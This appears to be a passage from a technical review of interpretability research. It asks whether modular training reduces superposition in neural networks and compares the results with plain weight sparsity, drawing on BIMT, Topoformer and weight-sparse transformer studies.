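
The share in the last column is slightly above 0.25 because even a random direction has somewhat more weight in one module than in the others.

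If a network's only task is to reconstruct its features, a penalty is unlikely to reduce superposition without raising the loss, because dropping a feature usually raises it. The experiment should therefore include a layer with more neurons than features, such as 400 neurons for 100 features. All the feature directions could then be perpendicular, so any overlap that ordinary training leaves is avoidable, and a penalty that removed it would reduce superposition without raising the loss.

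The features should be independent in some runs and occur together in groups in others, because co-occurrence affects how harmful it is to put related features in the same module. Researchers would need to test each penalty at several strengths and from several random starting points. They would compare the resulting networks with ordinary networks that have the same loss and overall weight size, and with networks that have the same number of connections removed at random.

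A result from toy models would then need to be checked in a real network. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over from their toy models but are much less certain that its geometry will. Pythia-70m would be convenient because Golechha and colleagues have already made its feed-forward layers highly clusterable and Bereska and colleagues have measured its effective features. The SAEs should cover a whole clustered layer, since an SAE trained on one module could miss features that extend into others. They should also be trained on the activations of neurons inside the feed-forward layer, where the modules are, rather than on the residual stream.

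To test whether modules can be studied separately, researchers could also train one SAE on the whole layer and four smaller ones on the individual modules, with the same total number of dictionary entries. If each feature is confined to one module, the four small SAEs together should reconstruct the activations about as well as the large one, with about as many features active at once. If features span all four modules, each small SAE would need its own entry for each one, and up to four times as many features could be active at once.

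## What does modularity cost, and would sparsity alone do as well?

A modular network that performs worse than an ordinary one may have less superposition only because it lost useful features, so performance is part of the evidence about superposition. Most published performance figures come from easy tasks, where modular training reduces performance only slightly. Many modular training methods also push weights towards zero, so their benefits might come from weight sparsity (having few nonzero weights) rather than from the modules.

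### Accuracy and loss

The table compares networks trained with and without each of three methods. The results for the eigenvalue penalty come from Filan and colleagues, those for brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) from *Seeing is Believing*, and those for Topoformer from Binhuraib and colleagues. Topoformer builds local connections into attention.

| Method | Task | Measure | Without | With |
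|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty | Reduced MNIST digits | Accuracy | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Eigenvalue penalty and pruning | Reduced MNIST digits | Accuracy | 93.4% (pruning only) | 89.6% |
| BIMT | MNIST digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| BIMT | Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| BIMT | Combining permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| BIMT | Two unrelated formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
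| BIMT | Sums of squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| BIMT | Distance formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| BIMT | In-context regression | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Topoformer, 1 layer | Sentiment of film reviews | Accuracy | 83% | 81% or 75% |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE language tasks | Average score | 76.9 | 75.3 |

Without pruning, the eigenvalue penalty did not reduce accuracy. With pruning, it raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%. But the penalty improved the arrangement of the weights only in the pruned networks, so the better arrangement came with lower accuracy. Accuracy on the training images also fell, from 93.0% to 88.8%, so the networks had trouble fitting even the data they were trained on. Pruning leaves about 1,200 of their roughly 12,000 weights, and the penalty may have made it harder to use the remaining weights well. When Filan and colleagues instead built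 clusters into the starting weights, they saw no loss of test accuracy.

BIMT kept full accuracy on the algorithmic tasks and made about a third more mistakes on MNIST. Its losses on the regression tasks rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11, but the errors were still small. For the distance formula, whose values range from 0 to about 2.8, the root-mean-square error grew from 0.011 to 0.036. Accuracy can stay the same despite changes like this, because a classifier is right whenever the correct answer gets the highest score, however narrow the margin.

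In the reinforcement-learning networks of Soligo and colleagues, a wiring penalty reduced performance more. At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the agent's total reward fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments and by 0.8% in a third. These networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

How much topographic training lowers performance depends heavily on the strength of the constraint. Deb and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs. When they matched the set-up of an earlier topographic method as closely as possible, performance fell by 3%, compared with 6% for the earlier method. With their strongest constraint, it fell by 25%. A larger network with a weak topographic loss performed about as well as a smaller ordinary one, so extra size can make up for a weak constraint.

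Their language models scored close to ordinary ones on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. BLiMP covers only a small part of what a language model learns. Topoformer's GLUE score also averages over tasks with different results. Its score fell from 82.1 to 75.1 on judging how similar two sentences are, but rose from 90.0 to 90.9 on sentiment. The control in the table has a single attention head, like Topoformer. A standard model with several heads scored 78.1 on average, so Topoformer's full drop in average score is closer to three points than to one and a half.

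### How modular can a language model become for free?

Golechha and colleagues asked how modular each layer of GPT-2 small could become without losing performance. They trained with the clusterability loss until the clusterability score stopped rising or performance began to fall, and called the score at that point the layer's maximum clusterability. This maximum differed between the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layers.

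This measure may understate how much real separation would raise the loss, because many weak connections between modules can remain even when the score is high. Pythia-70m, for example, reached 0.95 even with eight clusters, where a random matrix would score about 0.125. Testing real separation would require setting the remaining connections between modules to zero and measuring the loss again. The effect could also add up across layers, so even if each layer can become modular without raising the loss while the others stay dense, making all of them modular together might raise it.

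The modular version of Gemma did worse than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that circuits became smaller "without a decrease in overall performance" on the models and tasks investigated. The paper mentions this result alongside tests in which the researchers switched clusters on and off, so those interventions may account for some of the gap.

The paper also reports accuracy above 95% for every class of CIFAR-10 photographs. This is probably accuracy on the training images, because a network with one small convolutional layer usually gets well below 80% on new ones. If so, the result shows that a modular network can fit the data, but it doesn't show how well the network generalizes.

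### Why easy tasks hide the cost

Modularity does little harm when a network has spare capacity. The BIMT network for permutations used only nine of its 32 embedding neurons, and the networks for formulas had to compute only a few intermediate quantities. Removing most of their connections took away unused capacity.

A language model has many more useful features to represent than it has neurons. Suppose a task has 1,000 useful features, and leaving out the i-th most important one adds 1/i to the loss. If an ordinary layer has room for the top 400, the missing 600 add about 0.92. If modules reduce the room to 300 features, the missing 700 add about 1.20, which is 31% more. If a task has only 20 useful features, either layer can represent all of them, so an experiment on that task would show no increase in loss from modularity.

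Modularity is more likely to reduce a network's room for features when the network uses superposition, because features can no longer use combinations of neurons that cross module boundaries, and any feature that several modules need takes up room in each. The loss should therefore be greatest in networks with a lot of superposition, which are the networks researchers most need help interpreting.

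The existing results fit this prediction but don't test it well. The eigenvalue penalty substantially reduced performance only when pruning had left few weights, and Gemma lost performance where small networks on simple tasks often did not. But these networks differ in many other ways. A better test would keep a toy model's width fixed, increase the number of useful features, and check whether the performance lost to modularity starts to rise once the features outnumber the neurons.

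### Is L₁ regularization enough?

BIMT has three parts: L₁ regularization, distance costs and neuron swaps. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compared different combinations of them on a network with two hidden layers that had to compute

y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃

y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

An efficient network could calculate the two products separately and then add and subtract them. Training with all three parts of BIMT (L₁ regularization, distance costs and swaps) produced a network with two parallel modules. L₁ regularization alone produced a fairly sparse network that was not modular and had a higher test loss than the BIMT network. Ordinary training gave a slightly lower loss than BIMT. Adding only distance costs or only swaps to L₁ produced networks that were reasonably easy to read, though less so than with the full method.

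The researchers then pruned each network by setting its smallest parameters to zero, and plotted the test loss against the number of parameters that remained. BIMT and L₁ with distance penalties gave the best curves, ahead of L₁ alone. Distance penalties therefore seem to do more than remove connections, since they led to solutions that needed fewer. Swaps weren't necessary for this benefit.

This is only one toy problem, and the strength of each penalty matters. With the settings for formulas, turning off distance costs by setting A to zero reduces the average length of a connection between randomly chosen neurons from about 0.77 to 0.1. Plain L₁ regularization therefore puts much less pressure on the average weight unless the coefficient λ is raised to compensate. A fair comparison would tune λ separately for each combination.

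Two earlier results also suggest that sparsity explains much of the effect. Clune and colleagues got similar modularity without using connection length, and Nainani found BIMT clearly better than plain L₁ on only one of two tests.

Sparsity alone can also make the weights behind each task easier to separate. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) used ablation to find the weights each task depended on in networks that had learned several tasks. Without regularization, these sets of weights were large and did not fully preserve the task when used alone. With strong L₁ regularization, they were much smaller, and accuracy on the task stayed close to that of the full network. Early layers may still share features between tasks. The comparison was with unregularized networks, so it doesn't show whether a modularity penalty would have added anything.

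L₁ regularization doesn't reliably produce clusters, however. Filan and colleagues found that it lowered the n-cut, their measure of how much link strength leaves each group, before pruning but not after. Dropout worked better. In pruned MNIST networks divided into ten clusters, it increased the average gap between the n-cuts of the shuffled and trained networks from 0.26 to 0.73, while accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.9%. The eigenvalue penalty increased this gap by a similar amount and lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, but in smaller networks divided into 12 clusters. Dropout, an ordinary training technique, may therefore achieve much of what the eigenvalue penalty does.

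Kong and colleagues got higher accuracy by keeping related inputs together than by dividing them at random. This is the best evidence that the position of the connections matters as well as their sparsity. It suggests that good modules could improve on sparsity alone, but it doesn't show that a penalty would find them.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code to be sparse, without any pressure towards modules. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network, so weight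 sparsity was not the only constraint.

Dividing a layer into four modules restricts it much less than keeping only one weight in 1,000. Four modules leave a quarter of the weights, so a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs can still receive 512 of them. With one weight in 1,000, a neuron receives only a few inputs. This makes it difficult to spread a feature over many neurons, because each neuron that uses the feature needs its own connections.

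To test interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for a small circuit that reached a target loss with every other node held at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, or one channel of an attention head or of the residual stream. They measured circuit size by counting the nonzero weights between nodes in the circuit. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

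Some of this difference arises because circuit size is measured by counting weights. If a circuit has ten inputs and ten neurons, a dense model joins them with 100 weights, while a sparse model in which each neuron connects to two of the inputs uses only 20. The sparse circuit has a fifth of the weights but the same number of neurons. A 16-fold reduction in weights therefore doesn't mean that each task uses 16 times fewer neurons, although fewer connections do make a circuit easier to follow.

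The clearest circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

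Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding code. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Some superposition remained. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to the model, or that much wider models might remove it. Their main evidence for reduced superposition is circuit size and inspection of individual nodes, not a count of features per dimension.

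The models' width also contributed to the results. When the researchers made a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights, both its loss and its circuits improved. A wider model has more dimensions for its features, so superposition can fall without the model dropping any features. Modular training usually keeps the width the same, so a fair comparison would give the modular network the extra neurons too.

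A small circuit can also have many connections to the rest of the network, so it is not necessarily a separate module. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections. The circuit uses nine, and the other 32 join those components to the rest of the network. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Sparsity made these computations easier to trace but did not isolate them, so a researcher still has to check what else each component does.

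### Can people understand single weights?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights on ordinary text rather than chosen tasks. They removed one weight at a time and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote small computer programs with rules for when the weight should matter, such as "the previous word describes speech".

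A good rule should apply wherever the weight is needed and nowhere else. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, the opposite rule recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The researchers then tested each rule on ten new pieces of text and counted only weights whose average score was reliably high.

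| Model | Nonzero weights | Share of these with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | About 1% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | About 2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | Nearly all | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Nearly all | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. Testing on new text was also important, because 12.0% of the sampled weights in Pythia-70m passed on the text used to write the rules, but almost none passed reliably on the new text.

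The sparse model doesn't necessarily have more understandable weights in total. About 2,000 of the 100,000 positions in its matrices hold a nonzero weight, and about 190 of those weights would have a reliable rule. In the dense model, about 1,500 weights would have one. But only about 1,800 weights would remain unexplained in the sparse model, compared with 98,500 in the dense one.

Individual weights also have larger effects in sparse models, which makes it easier to find out what they do. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each model had no short, reliable rule for when they matter. Such a rule also provides little information about whether the features the weight connects overlap with others.

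### Compute

Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect the method to scale to the most capable models.

Much of the difficulty comes from hardware, because graphics processors multiply matrices in dense tiles and so gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense tiles can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units that can handle scattered weights.

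Modules could have an advantage in computation. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, split into four blocks, needs four dense multiplications with 256 × 256 matrices. This takes a quarter of the original arithmetic, and dense multiplication suits the hardware. A modularity penalty doesn't provide this saving by itself, because the computer can skip the connections between modules only if they are exactly zero.

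The penalties themselves add fairly little overhead, except for the eigenvalue penalty. Soligo and colleagues report 17% more training time, mostly because of the regularization, and Deb and colleagues report 1% to 2% overhead.

### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

To separate the effect of modularity from that of sparsity, researchers would need to compare networks with the same width, loss, number of nonzero weights and training compute. Compute matters partly because, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, longer training generally improved the loss but made the circuits larger. Two networks trained for different lengths of time could therefore differ in interpretability for reasons unrelated to modularity.

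For example, one network could have a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs divided into four blocks, which leaves 262,144 of its 1,048,576 weights. A second could keep the 262,144 largest weights wherever they are, and a third could keep the same number in random positions. All three would train for the same number of steps. Repeating this with more blocks, and so fewer weights, would give a curve of loss against sparsity for each method. Researchers could then compare superposition at points where the losses match. To include networks trained with penalties, they would remove each one's smallest weights until it had as many left as the others.

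No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest is the BIMT pruning experiment, which compares the loss of modular and merely sparse networks with equal numbers of parameters, but only on one toy regression. Gao and colleagues matched the loss of sparse and dense models, but included no modular networks, and their sparse models used far more compute. Kong and colleagues matched the number of neurons and nonzero weights, but accuracy differed and the groups came from the known answer.
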